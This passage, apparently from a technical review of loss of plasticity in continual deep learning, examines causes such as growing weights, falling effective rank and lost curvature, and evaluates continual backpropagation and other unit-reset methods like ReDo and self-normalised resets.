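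Lewandowski and colleagues trained a deep network with no activation function, so every unit was linear from the start, and its training error stayed low on every task. The tasks were easy enough for a linear model because the network's output had 7,840 adjustable dimensions for 1,280 pictures. The experiment shows that linear units do not make optimisation harder, but they may still leave a network unable to represent the solution to a harder task.

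### Growing weights

Weights tend to grow during training. In a network with normalisation layers, this makes learning slower. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss as a function of a set of weights $\theta$ whose output goes straight into a normaliser. Multiplying the weights by $c > 0$ changes nothing, because the normaliser removes the scale:

$$f(c\theta) = f(\theta)$$

Differentiating both sides with respect to $\theta$ gives $c\,\nabla f(c\theta) = \nabla f(\theta)$, and therefore

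$$\nabla f(c\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\nabla f(\theta)$$

The larger weights receive a smaller gradient. A step of a given length also matters less to them, since what counts is its size relative to the weights:

$$\frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla f(c\theta)\|}{\|c\theta\|} = \frac{1}{c^2}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,\|\nabla f(\theta)\|}{\|\theta\|}$$

If the weights grow fourfold, the gradient becomes four times smaller, so each update is sixteen times smaller relative to the weights. The effective learning rate, $\alpha/\|\theta\|^2$, therefore falls by a factor of sixteen even though the learning rate $\alpha$ is unchanged. With Adam it falls roughly fourfold, because Adam cancels out the change in the gradient's size.

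Plain gradient descent also causes the growth by itself. Since $f$ does not change when the weights are merely stretched, its gradient is at right angles to $\theta$. By Pythagoras, a step then always lengthens the weights:

$$\|\theta_{\text{new}}\|^2 = \|\theta\|^2 + \alpha^2\|\nabla f(\theta)\|^2$$

Researchers knew about this effect before they connected it with plasticity. *Online Normalization for Training Neural Networks* (2019) describes how the weights grow without limit at a fixed learning rate while each step has less relative effect, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) lists several earlier works that use a rate of the form $\alpha/\|\theta\|^2$. The slowdown can be useful on a single fixed task, where developers often lower the learning rate gradually on purpose, but a network that must keep learning new tasks may become too slow to learn them.

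The best evidence that weight growth harms plasticity comes from an experiment that changed only the scale of the weights. In their 2024 study of normalisation, Lyle and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, which they redrew 500 times. With layer normalisation, the weights grew, the outputs became less sensitive to changes in the weights, and performance on later tasks fell. When they repeated the run and shrank the weights back to their initial norm after every task, the network kept performing as well as a freshly initialised one, even though the rescaling did not change its outputs.

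In the same experiment, a network without normalisation layers also got worse as its weights grew, but its gradients exploded instead of fading. In *A Unified Noise-Curvature View of Loss of Trainability*, Baveja, Lewandowski and Schmidt (2025) likewise found that the effective step of an Adam-trained network drifted upwards from task to task, even with L2 regularisation. So growing weights can make steps too small or too large, depending on the network's design. They can also be harmless. Baveja and colleagues compared two networks with different leaky ReLU slopes whose weights grew by similar amounts, and only one of them failed.

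### Falling effective rank

A layer with 1,000 units may carry much less than 1,000 units' worth of information. To measure this, researchers put the layer's activations for many inputs into a matrix, with one row per input and one column per unit, and compute its singular values $\sigma_1, \sigma_2, \dots$, which say how strongly the data vary along each independent direction. One common definition of effective rank is

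$$\text{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Values in the proportions 97, 1, 1 and 1 give about 1.2, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. (Other papers use the same name for the number of singular values needed to reach 99 per cent of the total.)

If a network's features have collapsed to a few directions, the output layer has few distinct features to combine for a new task. Dead units and duplicate units both lower the rank of the features. Joudaki and colleagues prove that exact duplicates remain duplicates under gradient descent, with or without momentum, and under Adam. They also trained a network, built a wider one by copying its units, and found that even after further training the wider network could do only what the smaller one could. In fully connected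 networks, however, a single step with noise of 1 per cent of the gradient's norm was enough to start moving the network past this limit. A small disturbance also moved image Transformers past the limit, but not far.

Joudaki and colleagues argue that ordinary training pulls networks towards such states because compressing the features to a few directions often helps them generalise on the current task. This would explain why the problem goes unnoticed in a network that learns only one task.

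Evidence that low rank itself causes plasticity loss is weaker. Lewandowski and colleagues added a penalty that kept the feature rank of a leaky ReLU network high, but the network still lost plasticity. Between the fifth and tenth tasks, both its rank and its error rose. A different network, with tanh units, kept its plasticity even though its rank fell.

Wang and colleagues prove that a network can have nearly full rank and be unable to learn at all. Their proof uses a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = v^\top \text{ReLU}(Wx)$. For example, the hidden layer might give 98 of 100 inputs distinct features and output only zeros for the other two, while the output weights $v$ are all zero. In a new task, the correct outputs are +1 and −1 for those two inputs and 0 for the rest. The network is already right on the 98, so they contribute no gradient. It is wrong on the other two, but their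 features are zero, so $v$ gets no gradient from them, and $W$ gets none because $v$ is zero. The weights therefore never change, even though the effective rank is 98. If $W$ is instead random and the hidden layer is wide enough, a single gradient step very probably removes most of the error.

A network is unlikely to reach exactly this state in practice. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ordering pairs by effective rank was correct for about 86 per cent of them on Permuted MNIST and 70 per cent on Slowly-Changing Regression. Effective rank is therefore a useful warning sign, but the penalty experiment suggests that raising it does not cure loss of plasticity.

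### Loss of curvature

The remaining possible cause involves the shape of the loss surface that gradient descent moves across. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the corresponding eigenvalue measures how sharply the surface curves in that direction. When an eigenvalue is close to zero, the slope hardly changes along its eigenvector.

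*Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* shows in a simplified case why curvature affects learning speed. The authors replace the network with a linear approximation and use a squared-error loss. The error then splits into independent components, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda$ from a matrix closely related to the Hessian. After $K$ steps of size $\alpha$, the fraction of a component that remains is

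$$(1 - \alpha\lambda)^K$$

With a step size of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, a component with $\lambda = 1$ shrinks to about 0.004 per cent of its original size, while one with $\lambda = 0.01$ keeps about 90 per cent. If earlier training has flattened most directions, most of a new task's error is likely to lie in those directions, where the network can barely reduce it in the time available. A larger step size does not always help, because steps large enough for the flat directions overshoot in the sharp ones.

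Lewandowski and colleagues estimated the rank of the Hessian at the start of each new task on four image benchmarks, and found that it fell whenever plasticity did. *Spectral Collapse* reports the same pattern on Continual ImageNet, where the network had many usable directions of curvature at task 50 but only a few isolated ones by task 300. For Permuted MNIST, the paper also proves that scrambling the pixels does not by itself change the relevant matrix in an extremely wide network, so the flattening must come from training on earlier tasks.

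Training seems to harm later learning more than random changes to the weights do. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues trained one network on changing targets and moved an identical copy at random, with steps of the same size. The curvature of the loss in its sharpest directions grew much faster in the trained network. The trained network's gradients for different inputs also began to conflict, so an update that helped with one input made another worse. When the researchers gave partly trained agents a new task, the agents' loss fell more slowly and less steadily the longer they had trained before, but it did not get stuck at a high level.

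Curvature fits more of the evidence than the other explanations, but it has exceptions. Baveja and colleagues trained a network with L2 regularisation on MNIST with random labels. Its Hessian kept a high rank, yet its accuracy fell to about 10 per cent, which is chance for ten classes. They attribute such cases to noise, arguing that when random differences between batches of examples outweigh the common signal, training steps stop making progress even on a well-curved surface.

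The measure that predicted plasticity best in Wang and colleagues' tests combines the strength of the gradient $g$ on the new task with its reliability:

$$\text{optimisation readiness} = \frac{\|g\|^2}{J} \times \frac{\|g\|^2}{\|g\|^2 + V}$$

Here $J$ is the loss and $V$ the variance of the gradient between batches. The formula ordered about 90 per cent of pairs correctly on Permuted MNIST and 98 per cent or more on Slowly-Changing Regression. However, it uses the new task's labels to estimate how much the next step will help, so it can detect lost plasticity but does not identify the cause. Loss of curvature explains somewhat more, but Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what makes networks lose it.

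### What a single neuron can prove

Farias and Jozefiak studied a case small enough for exact proofs: a single ReLU unit that has to imitate another. The learner has weights $w$, the target has weights $v$, and the last entry of each is the bias. The inputs $x$ come from a normal distribution in $d$ dimensions, with a constant 1 added for the bias. The loss is

$$L(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{ReLU}(w^\top x) - \text{ReLU}(v^\top x))^2\big]$$

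A perfect imitation has zero loss, so the learner's average regret over $T$ steps is its average loss, $R_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L(w_t)$. If the learner eventually succeeds, its average regret goes to zero.

Earlier work showed that gradient descent very probably succeeds if the target is fixed before the learner draws its random starting weights. Farias and Jozefiak instead let an adversary see the starting weights $w_0$ before picking the target. This represents a change of task, where $w_0$ is the solution to the old task and may be a terrible starting point for the new one.

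The adversary's best move is to point the target the opposite way. With one input, let the learner start with weight 1 and bias 0, so it is active when $x > 0$. Let the target have weight −1 and bias −0.5, so it is active when $x < -0.5$. The two are never active together. Whenever the learner is active, the right answer is zero, so gradient descent teaches it to output less. Where the target is active, the learner is silent and gets no gradient. It therefore shrinks towards permanent silence without ever receiving the information that it should turn round. L2 regularisation pulls the weights towards zero as well, which only pushes it further the same way. Farias and Jozefiak prove that for small enough step sizes and any regularisation strength below $2d$,

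$$R_T > L(0) > 0 \quad \text{for every } T$$

where $L(0)$ is the loss of a unit that always outputs zero. The learner never does better on average than a dead unit, however long it trains.

They then add an idealised reset. An oracle knows the learner's exact average activity over all possible inputs. When that activity falls to a small threshold $\delta$ or below, the learner draws new random weights and starts again. A badly placed learner fades, the oracle notices, and the learner gets another chance to start on the right side. The expected average regret is then at most of order

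$$\frac{d^2 \ln T}{T}$$

which goes to zero as training continues. The proof needs some favourable conditions, including that the target's bias is not too negative and that the random weights have a suitable length relative to the target's.

The theorems show how a good solution to one task can leave a network unable to learn the next, and why reinitialising the weights at random can succeed where regularisation fails. But they explain much less about deep networks. A wide layer contains units that point in many directions, so some will usually be active where the target is, and the layers below can revive a silent unit. The theorems also rely on an adversary who switches once to the worst possible task, whereas the networks in the long experiments declined over hundreds of ordinary tasks. The proof covers only units that fall silent, not units that become linear, growing weights or flattened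 curvature.

Farias and Jozefiak's own experiments show that deep networks can differ greatly from the single unit. On random labels for MNIST, a network trained with plain gradient descent averaged 11 per cent accuracy over the last tenth of the tasks. L2 regularisation, which cannot save the single unit, raised this to 80 per cent, or 95 per cent with Adam in place of plain gradient descent. Their reset method did better, reaching 97 per cent with plain gradient descent and 98 per cent with Adam, but L2 regularisation clearly preserved much of the network's plasticity.

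### One cause or several?

In 2023, Lyle and colleagues tested four of the suspected causes: the number of dead units, the size of the weights, and the rank of the features and of the weight matrices. They trained 128 agents on simple reinforcement learning problems made from image collections, varying the task, the images, the optimiser and the random seed, and regularly tested each agent with their random-target probe. They reasoned that a property that causes loss of plasticity should be related to it in the same way in every setting, but none of the four was. Larger weights went with greater loss of plasticity in agents trained on CIFAR-10 images, and with slightly less in those trained on MNIST digits. For feature rank and dead units, the direction of the relationship depended on how the problem gave out rewards. Most of the correlations were also weak.

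This rules out each property as the single explanation. Each could still contribute, because a real cause can correlate inconsistently with plasticity loss when other causes are also at work. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, which Lyle and several of the same colleagues published a year later, gives an example. Growing weights can ruin a network, but a network whose units have all died gets no gradients, so its weights stop growing and stay small even though it cannot learn at all.

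The 2024 paper argues that plasticity loss has several independent causes, so fixing one leaves the network open to the others. Besides dead units, linear units and growing weights, it identifies large targets, which can cause plasticity loss even if the data doesn't change. The researchers trained networks to output random numbers for MNIST pictures and added a constant to all the targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks later learned new targets, even when the same constant was added to those too. A single direction in the features came to encode the constant and became much larger than the others. In reinforcement learning, an agent's predictions of future reward often grow as it improves, and the researchers think this effect accounts for much of the plasticity loss that earlier studies found there.

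If the causes are independent, the effects of remedies for different causes should add up. The researchers combined layer normalisation, which keeps the sums $z$ in a healthy range, with L2 regularisation, which limits the size of the weights. Over 20 tasks made from CIFAR-10, the combination left almost no loss of plasticity, and accuracy tended to improve from task to task. It also helped on photographs of wild animals where the location kept changing, which is closer to how data shifts in practice.

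Twenty tasks is a short sequence, however, and in the *Spectral Collapse* experiments the combination worked on three benchmarks but did poorly on Permuted MNIST. It must therefore leave at least one cause of plasticity loss unaddressed. The 2024 paper does not present its list of causes as complete. The case that plasticity loss has several causes is stronger than the case for any single one, but nobody can yet inspect a network and reliably tell which is responsible.

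## How does continual backpropagation work, and how well?

Continual backpropagation (CBP) tries to keep a network plastic without first working out what has damaged it. Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood (2021), in *Continual Backprop*, reasoned that only the weights of a learner change during training. If it learned well at first and learns badly later, its starting weights must have had some helpful property that training destroyed. That property might be their small size, their variety, or the absence of stuck units. Drawing new weights from the starting distribution restores all of these at once, so CBP keeps doing this throughout training, for a few units at a time. (The premise holds only for plain gradient descent, because Adam also carries running averages from one task to the next.)

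### The algorithm

After each ordinary gradient step, CBP goes through the hidden layers and updates a score for every unit. This score, the utility, estimates how much the unit contributes to the next layer. In the *Nature* study, Dohare and colleagues define it as

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|a_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

Here $a_i$ is the unit's current output, $w_{ik}$ is its outgoing weight to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\eta$ is 0.99, so the utility is a running average over roughly the last hundred steps. Suppose a unit outputs 2 and has outgoing weights of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2. Its contribution is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$. Another unit outputs 5, but its outgoing weights are only 0.01, −0.02 and 0.01, so it contributes just 0.2 to the next layer despite being more active. A dead unit contributes nothing, so its utility shrinks by 1 per cent per step, and after 500 steps less than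 1 per cent of the old value is left.

Two settings determine when CBP resets a unit. The maturity threshold $m$ protects new units: a unit is eligible for a reset only when more than $m$ steps have passed since its last one. The replacement rate $\rho$ is the fraction of eligible units to reset at each step. This usually comes to much less than one unit, so CBP adds up the fractions in a counter for each layer:

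$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\, n_{\text{eligible}}$$

When the counter $c$ exceeds 1, CBP resets the eligible unit with the lowest utility and subtracts 1 from $c$. In a layer of 500 mature units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, $c$ grows by 0.005 per step, so CBP resets one unit about every 200 steps.

Resets are infrequent, but they accumulate over a long experiment. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the last layer of the network had 512 units and used the same replacement rate, so about one unit was reset every 200 steps. While there were only five classes to learn, 200 steps took eight passes through the data. Over the whole experiment, which lasted about a million steps, that layer had roughly 5,400 resets, an average of more than ten per unit. The resets may be unevenly spread, because a unit that stays useful may never be reset, while another position in the layer may be reset repeatedly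 if each new unit fails to become useful.

To reset a unit, CBP draws new incoming weights from the distribution used to initialize the layer. It sets the unit's outgoing weights, utility and age to zero. With Adam, it also clears the running averages for all these weights, because otherwise the old unit's gradients would affect the size of the new unit's steps.

These choices keep the disturbance small. Removing the old unit probably changes the next layer's input only slightly, because CBP replaces the unit with the lowest utility. The new unit adds nothing at first because its outgoing weights are zero. Resets are also rare, so gradient descent usually has many steps to repair any damage before the next one.

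Starting the outgoing weights at zero also delays learning in the incoming weights, because their gradient passes back through the outgoing weights. At the first step, only the outgoing weights can learn. If the random incoming weights produce a useful signal, the outgoing weights grow and the incoming weights begin to learn too. The unit's utility is close to zero during this time, so without the maturity threshold, CBP would probably reset the same unit again the next time. The threshold was 100 steps on Continual ImageNet, 1,000 on CIFAR-100 and 10,000 on the ant task.

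Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that the utility is a rule of thumb. It measures a unit's effect only on the next layer, so a unit can score highly because it connects strongly to units that have little effect on the output. It also reflects only current data. A unit that was essential for an old task but is inactive on the current one becomes a candidate for resetting, so CBP does nothing to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Units that have become linear can also avoid being reset, because their utility may still be high.

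### From feature search to CBP

Dohare and colleagues trace the idea of generating random features and keeping the useful ones to Pandemonium, a design for a learning machine that Oliver Selfridge presented in the late 1950s. In *Online Learning with Random Representations*, Sutton and Whitehead (1993) found that simple methods based on random features could learn significantly better than backpropagation when examples arrived one at a time.

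CBP descends directly from the generate-and-test method that Mahmood and Sutton (2013) proposed in *Representation Search through Generate and Test*. Elsayed (2022) describes the method in detail in *Investigating Generate and Test for Online Representation Search with Softmax Outputs*. The network had a single output and one hidden layer, whose units could output only 0 or 1. Gradient descent trained the outgoing weights, but the incoming weights changed only through search. A generator created units with random incoming weights, and a tester ranked the existing units by a running average of the size of their outgoing weight. At each step, the method replaced the lowest-ranked units, a small share of the total. New units started with an outgoing weight of zero, as in CBP, but their score started at the median of the other units' scores. This protected them from immediate replacement, as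 the maturity threshold does in CBP.

Elsayed also found that scores based on the size of outgoing weights can rank units wrongly in a classifier. Most classifiers turn their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the outputs. A unit with outgoing weights of 5, 5 and 5 to three classes raises all three outputs equally, so it doesn't change the probabilities. A unit with weights of 1, −1 and 0 changes them but gets a lower score. The CBP utility also sums the absolute outgoing weights, so it has the same weakness in the last hidden layer of a classifier.

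The 2021 version of CBP extended generate-and-test to networks with many layers and outputs, modern activation functions and optimisers such as Adam. Gradient descent now trained all the weights, including the incoming weights of new units. Its utility was a running average of a more elaborate quantity than the one in the *Nature* study:

$$y_i = \frac{|a_i - \bar a_i|\,\sum_k |w_{ik}|}{\sum_j |w_{ji}|}$$

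Here $\bar a_i$ is the unit's average output and the $w_{ji}$ are its incoming weights. Subtracting the average makes sense because a unit that always outputs 3 only adds a constant to the next layer, which that layer's biases can learn to supply. Dividing by the incoming weights favours units whose incoming weights are small, because these units can still change quickly. Adam limits the size of each step, so the same step changes a small weight by a larger proportion than a large one.

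Dohare and colleagues tested the parts of this formula in 2021 on an early form of Slowly-Changing Regression, using a tanh network trained with Adam. The full formula did better than any of its parts. It also did better than choosing units at random, so on this problem it mattered which units CBP reset. On the ant task, leaving out the division by the incoming weights made performance significantly worse, especially towards the end. The *Nature* version uses neither refinement, but CBP still worked well there.

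### Results against simpler remedies

The *Nature* study compares CBP with L2 regularisation and with shrink and perturb, which here shrinks the weights and adds noise at every training step.

On Continual ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues extended the sequence to 5,000 tasks. All three methods preserved plasticity, and CBP reached the highest accuracy. On the 5,000th task, CBP was only slightly more accurate than a fresh network, but it reached its best accuracy in ten passes through the data, compared with about 125 for the fresh network. CBP had therefore kept something from earlier tasks that made learning faster, which resetting the whole network would have erased.

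The researchers chose each method's settings by its average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks. This compares the methods fairly at their best, but someone training a network on a real stream of data can't tune it on tasks that haven't arrived yet, so each method's sensitivity to its settings matters a great deal. On Online Permuted MNIST, L2 regularisation and shrink-and-perturb helped only within a small range of settings and made the loss of plasticity worse outside it, while CBP was stable across a wide range of replacement rates.

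The methods also differed more clearly on that benchmark. L2 regularisation reduced the decline but did not stop it. Shrink and perturb almost eliminated it, and CBP showed no decline over the 800 tasks. CBP also did better than resetting the entire network for each task would have, again because it could build on earlier learning.

On CIFAR-100, the standard system ended 5 per cent below a retrained network, even though it used tuned L2 regularisation. Adding noise to the weights reduced this gap, and continual backpropagation removed it, with a final accuracy of 76.13 per cent on all 100 classes.

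Dohare and colleagues also found that, in the standard CIFAR-100 system, the share of units active less than 1 per cent of the time rose rapidly as classes were added. With CBP, almost no units were this inactive, and the rank of the features in the last hidden layer (the number of singular values that make up 99 per cent of the total) stayed high. On Permuted MNIST, up to 25 per cent of the units died under ordinary backpropagation with a step size of 0.01, while CBP again left almost no dead units and prevented the weights from growing.

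The low number of dead units is weaker evidence than it looks. CBP resets the units with the lowest utility, and a dead unit's utility falls towards zero, so CBP would remove dead units even if they had nothing to do with plasticity. The rank results on Permuted MNIST are also hard to explain simply. CBP kept the effective rank higher than ordinary backpropagation did, but L2 regularisation and shrink-and-perturb both learned better than ordinary backpropagation despite producing a lower rank.

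On the ant task, the researchers report results for CBP only with a small amount of L2 regularisation, because CBP alone was highly sensitive to its settings. Comparing this combination with standard PPO exaggerates its benefit, because all the methods other than standard PPO also used a better-tuned Adam. The tuning gave Adam's two running averages the same decay rate, which avoids oversized steps. It helped PPO considerably when the friction kept changing, but the agent still got worse over time. Adding L2 regularisation, with or without CBP, largely preserved the agent's plasticity.

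With constant friction, standard PPO improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. By 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. The agent with CBP and L2 regularisation kept improving for all 50 million steps. L2 regularisation alone prevented a decline only when it was ten times as strong as in the combination, and at that strength it kept the weights so small that the agent got stuck with a mediocre way of walking. Much of CBP's benefit here seems to come from making weaker regularisation sufficient. The combination also prevented a decline in two other simulated walking tasks, while L2 regularisation alone did not always.

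### A test on simulated robots

According to the *Nature* study, CBP is unlikely to help much when a network learns only a few tasks. A more recent experiment with a modified version of CBP is relevant to this prediction. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning in Robotics*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated robots could adapt to a sudden change. The robots learned from a stream, meaning that after every step the algorithm updated the network using only the latest experience and then discarded it.

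The researchers first trained each robot's network with PPO in the usual way. The robot then practised the familiar task for 500,000 steps of streaming before something changed, such as a leg getting stuck on a four-legged robot. It had another 1.5 million steps to adapt. Every 10,000 steps, the researchers measured how often it succeeded over 50 attempts. They tested an optimiser that limits the size of each weight update, alone, with CBP and with layer normalisation. The table gives the highest success rate during adaptation, followed by the average, in per cent. Each figure is a mean of five runs.

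| Robot and change | Optimiser alone | With CBP | With layer normalisation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Four-legged robot, stuck leg | 96.8 / 74.7 | 92.0 / 69.7 | 86.4 / 53.8 |
| Four-legged robot, shifted goals | 65.6 / 18.1 | 60.4 / 24.6 | 84.8 / 43.6 |
| Four-legged robot, slippery floor | 36.8 / 9.7 | 34.4 / 14.7 | 67.6 / 27.8 |
| Robot arm pushing a cube, shifted goal | 49.6 / 23.4 | 39.6 / 11.0 | 78.4 / 23.3 |
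| Humanoid moving a box, impaired joints | 14.8 / 5.9 | 15.2 / 6.7 | 24.8 / 12.2 |

CBP did not clearly raise the highest success rate in any of the five tests, and in four it was lower than with the optimiser alone. The average rose in three tests, but only by a small amount compared with the differences between runs. On the slippery floor, for example, the average with CBP was 14.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 8.8. When the goals shifted, the robot with CBP began recovering first, but its performance had also fallen the most during the 500,000 steps before the shift. For the arm and the humanoid, Vitchutripop and colleagues had to lower the replacement rate to make training more stable.

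Layer normalisation did better in most of the tests. The comparison was not fully controlled, because the networks with layer normalisation needed their own initial training and so started the streaming phase from different weights.

The modified utility may also have hurt CBP's performance. The networks used tanh units, whose output is always between −1 and 1. When such a unit saturates near either end, its gradient almost vanishes, but the original formula can still give it a high utility because $|a|$ is close to 1. Vitchutripop and colleagues therefore replaced $|a|$ with $1 - a^2$, which is the slope of tanh and falls to zero as the unit saturates. But this factor is largest when a unit outputs zero, so a unit that always outputs zero, and therefore contributes nothing, can keep a high utility as long as its outgoing weights are large.

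The experiment was also very different from the problem CBP was designed for, because each robot faced a single change rather than hundreds or thousands. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether CBP preserves plasticity over a long run, but they give no strong reason to add it to a trained robot that has to adapt once.

### Is randomness necessary?

Dohare and colleagues conclude much more from their results than that CBP works. In the abstract of the *Nature* study, they write that "sustained deep learning requires a random, non-gradient component". They similarly conclude in the 2021 paper that gradient descent alone is not enough for continual learning. In the abstract of their later preprint, they more cautiously write that L2 regularisation substantially eases the loss of plasticity, particularly when combined with random changes to the weights.

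The first objection comes from the *Nature* study's own results. L2 regularisation with strength $\lambda$ changes the training step to

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\alpha\lambda)\,\theta - \alpha\nabla J(\theta)$$

Training with L2 regularisation is ordinary gradient descent on the loss $J(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$, with no added random values. Yet on Continual ImageNet, the network trained this way kept improving over 5,000 tasks. That improvement therefore did not require any randomness beyond the random starting weights and random order of examples that ordinary training already has.

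Shrink-and-perturb is L2 regularisation plus noise, so comparing the two is the best way to isolate the effect of randomness. On Permuted MNIST, the noise made a large difference. The pixel values there are never negative, and Dohare and colleagues point out that a dead ReLU unit in the first layer stays dead. L2 regularisation cannot revive it, but random noise can push its weighted sum above zero for some inputs, allowing it to learn again. Noise also helped on CIFAR-100, where both methods used the same strength of L2 regularisation, but it brought no marked improvement on the ant task.

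CBP's advantage over L2 regularisation is harder to attribute to randomness, because CBP does more than add random weights. It also finds units that contribute little and clears their old weights so that they can learn again. The new weights must differ between units, since units with identical weights would learn identical things, but they may not need to be drawn at random each time. CBP could instead save every unit's original weights and restore them. If that worked equally well, the benefit would come from returning units to a good starting point, not from continued randomness. The *Nature* study does not include this comparison.

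The need for randomness also seems to depend on the activation function and the optimiser. In the 2021 experiments on the early form of Slowly-Changing Regression, L2 regularisation with plain gradient descent was stable for tanh units but not for ReLU units. With Adam, performance under L2 regularisation did not decline for any activation function tested. L2 regularisation did better than CBP with sigmoid and ELU but worse with ReLU and leaky ReLU.

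Other remedies also work without adding new random values. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* lists several penalties on weights that move away from their initial values. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, combining layer normalisation with L2 regularisation worked well over 20 tasks.

The best theoretical support for the claim is Farias and Jozefiak's proof about a single ReLU unit, but it may not carry over to wide networks. The experiments support the narrower claim that randomness can preserve plasticity in some cases where L2 regularisation fails, particularly when units die and cannot recover. L2 regularisation might eventually fail on Continual ImageNet too, but nothing in the first 5,000 tasks suggests this, and CBP might also eventually fail.

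## How do other reset methods decide what to reset?

CBP scores each unit by its contribution to the next layer, resets the lowest-scoring mature units at a fixed rate, and gives them random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero. Researchers can change one of these three choices without changing the others, as Vitchutripop and colleagues did when they rewrote the score for tanh units. A method can also reset more or less of the network, from all of it down to single weights, as in Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' selective weight reinitialisation.

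### Resets without a score

The bluntest method resets whole layers without computing a score. Nikishin and colleagues, who described the primacy bias, responded to it by periodically resetting the last layers of the agent's network. *Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a software library for comparing such methods, can also reset every layer.

Such a reset erases much or all of what the agent has learned. Many reinforcement learning agents can recover because they keep a replay buffer, a store of past experience that they train on. The reset leaves the buffer intact, so the new layers can learn from it. PPO cannot recover this way because it discards its experience after a few rounds of updates. Resetting only the last layers preserves the features in the layers below, but also any damage there.

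Plasticity injection, another method in the library, renews the last layer without changing the network's output at that moment. It keeps the old layer $h_{\text{old}}$ and adds two identical copies of a newly initialised layer, one with a minus sign:

$$h(x) = h_{\text{old}}(x) + h_{\text{new}}(x) - h_{\text{copy}}(x)$$

The two copies cancel at first. Training then changes only $h_{\text{new}}$, while the other two stay frozen.

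Shrink and perturb changes every weight, but only part of the way. In Yuan and colleagues' version, the step is

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,\theta + \beta\,\theta_{\text{init}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{init}}$ is a new random draw from the starting distribution. With $\beta = 1$ this is a full reset of the network. With $\beta = 0.1$, seven rounds leave about 48 per cent of the original weights, apart from whatever training adds in between. The method treats a unit that the network depends on exactly like a dead one. In their survey, Klein and colleagues report that CBP and other targeted methods do substantially better than untargeted resets on tasks where plasticity loss is severe.

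### Dormant units

Sokar and colleagues introduced ReDo, short for "recycling dormant neurons", in 2023. At fixed intervals, ReDo uses a batch of training data to compute each unit's dormancy score $s_i$, which is the unit's average activity divided by the average for its layer. It then resets every unit whose score is at or below a threshold $\tau$.

ReDo sets the new weights the same way as CBP, but the number of resets depends on the state of the network. ReDo may replace no units at one check and hundreds at the next, whereas CBP keeps replacing units at the same rate even if all of them are useful.

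The score doesn't include outgoing weights, and it can be low for a specialised unit that is useful. Suppose a unit outputs 1 on a rare kind of picture, which makes up one in a hundred, and 0 on the rest, while the average activity in its layer is 0.5. Its score is $0.01/0.5 = 0.02$, so a threshold of 0.1 would cause it to be reset, even if no other unit detects those pictures.

### Silence that is too long for the unit

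Self-normalised resets (SNR), which Farias and Jozefiak propose alongside their single-neuron theorems, compare each unit's recent activity with its own past activity. A unit that has been silent for 50 examples is probably dead if it usually fires on every second one, but that silence is normal for a unit that fires on one example in a hundred.

SNR treats firing, meaning any nonzero output, as a random event. If a healthy unit fires on a fraction $p$ of examples, independently each time, the probability that it stays silent for $a$ examples in a row is $(1-p)^a$. SNR counts the examples since each unit last fired and resets the unit when this probability falls to a small threshold $\eta$:

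$$(1-p)^a \le \eta, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad a \ge \frac{\ln \eta}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Farias and Jozefiak's implementation stores only the average gap between a unit's firings over a recent window, and sets $p$ to one divided by that average. In principle, the method could instead compare the time since the unit last fired with a full record of its earlier gaps.

Suppose $\eta$ is 0.01, and one unit fires on half of all examples while another fires on 1 per cent. SNR resets the first after 7 consecutive silent examples and the second after 459. If the limit were 7 for both, the second unit would often be reset while working normally, because 93 per cent of its normal silences last at least that long. Raising the limit to 459 for both would avoid most of these resets, but if the first unit died, it would be reset 452 examples later than under SNR.

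A compromise also does worse. With a limit of 233 for both, the total wait for two dead units is the same as under SNR. But now 9.6 per cent of the quiet unit's healthy silences trigger a reset. The two false-alarm rates add up to about 9.6 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent under SNR. Farias and Jozefiak prove that this ratio can grow without limit as delays become less costly, and that it grows faster the more the firing rates differ. (When the rates are very far apart, it grows roughly like $1/\sqrt{\eta}$.)

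They derive SNR from a standard problem in statistics, where an observer watches a unit and must decide whether it is alive or dead. The best rule minimises

$$P(\text{reset} \mid \text{alive}) + P(\text{keep} \mid \text{dead}) + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[\tau \mid \text{alive}] + \mathbb{E}[\tau \mid \text{dead}]\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the number of examples before the decision and $\lambda$ is the cost of waiting for one more. If $\lambda$ is less than $p/2$, the best rule is to declare the unit alive as soon as it fires, and dead once its silence is so long that a healthy unit would match it with probability at most $\lambda/(p-\lambda)$.

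SNR uses one $\eta$ for all units, which is optimal only if $\lambda$ is proportional to $p$. Farias and Jozefiak assume this because late detection matters more for units that fire often. If the penalty for waiting, $\lambda$, were instead 0.001 for every unit, the best limits in the example would be 9 and 219 rather than 7 and 459. SNR's single $\eta$ therefore depends on this assumption, but the best limits differ between units either way.

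A bigger problem is that the derivation covers a single decision, while a healthy unit goes silent many times. Under the same model, the busy unit would by chance have a run of seven silent examples about once every 250 examples, and SNR would reset it each time. Real units do not fire independently at a constant rate, so this is only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate. A unit may also go quiet after a change of task because the new data rarely contain what it detects, and SNR would then reset it and lose whatever it had learned. The test also cannot detect units that have become linear, because they never go silent.

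### How SNR compares

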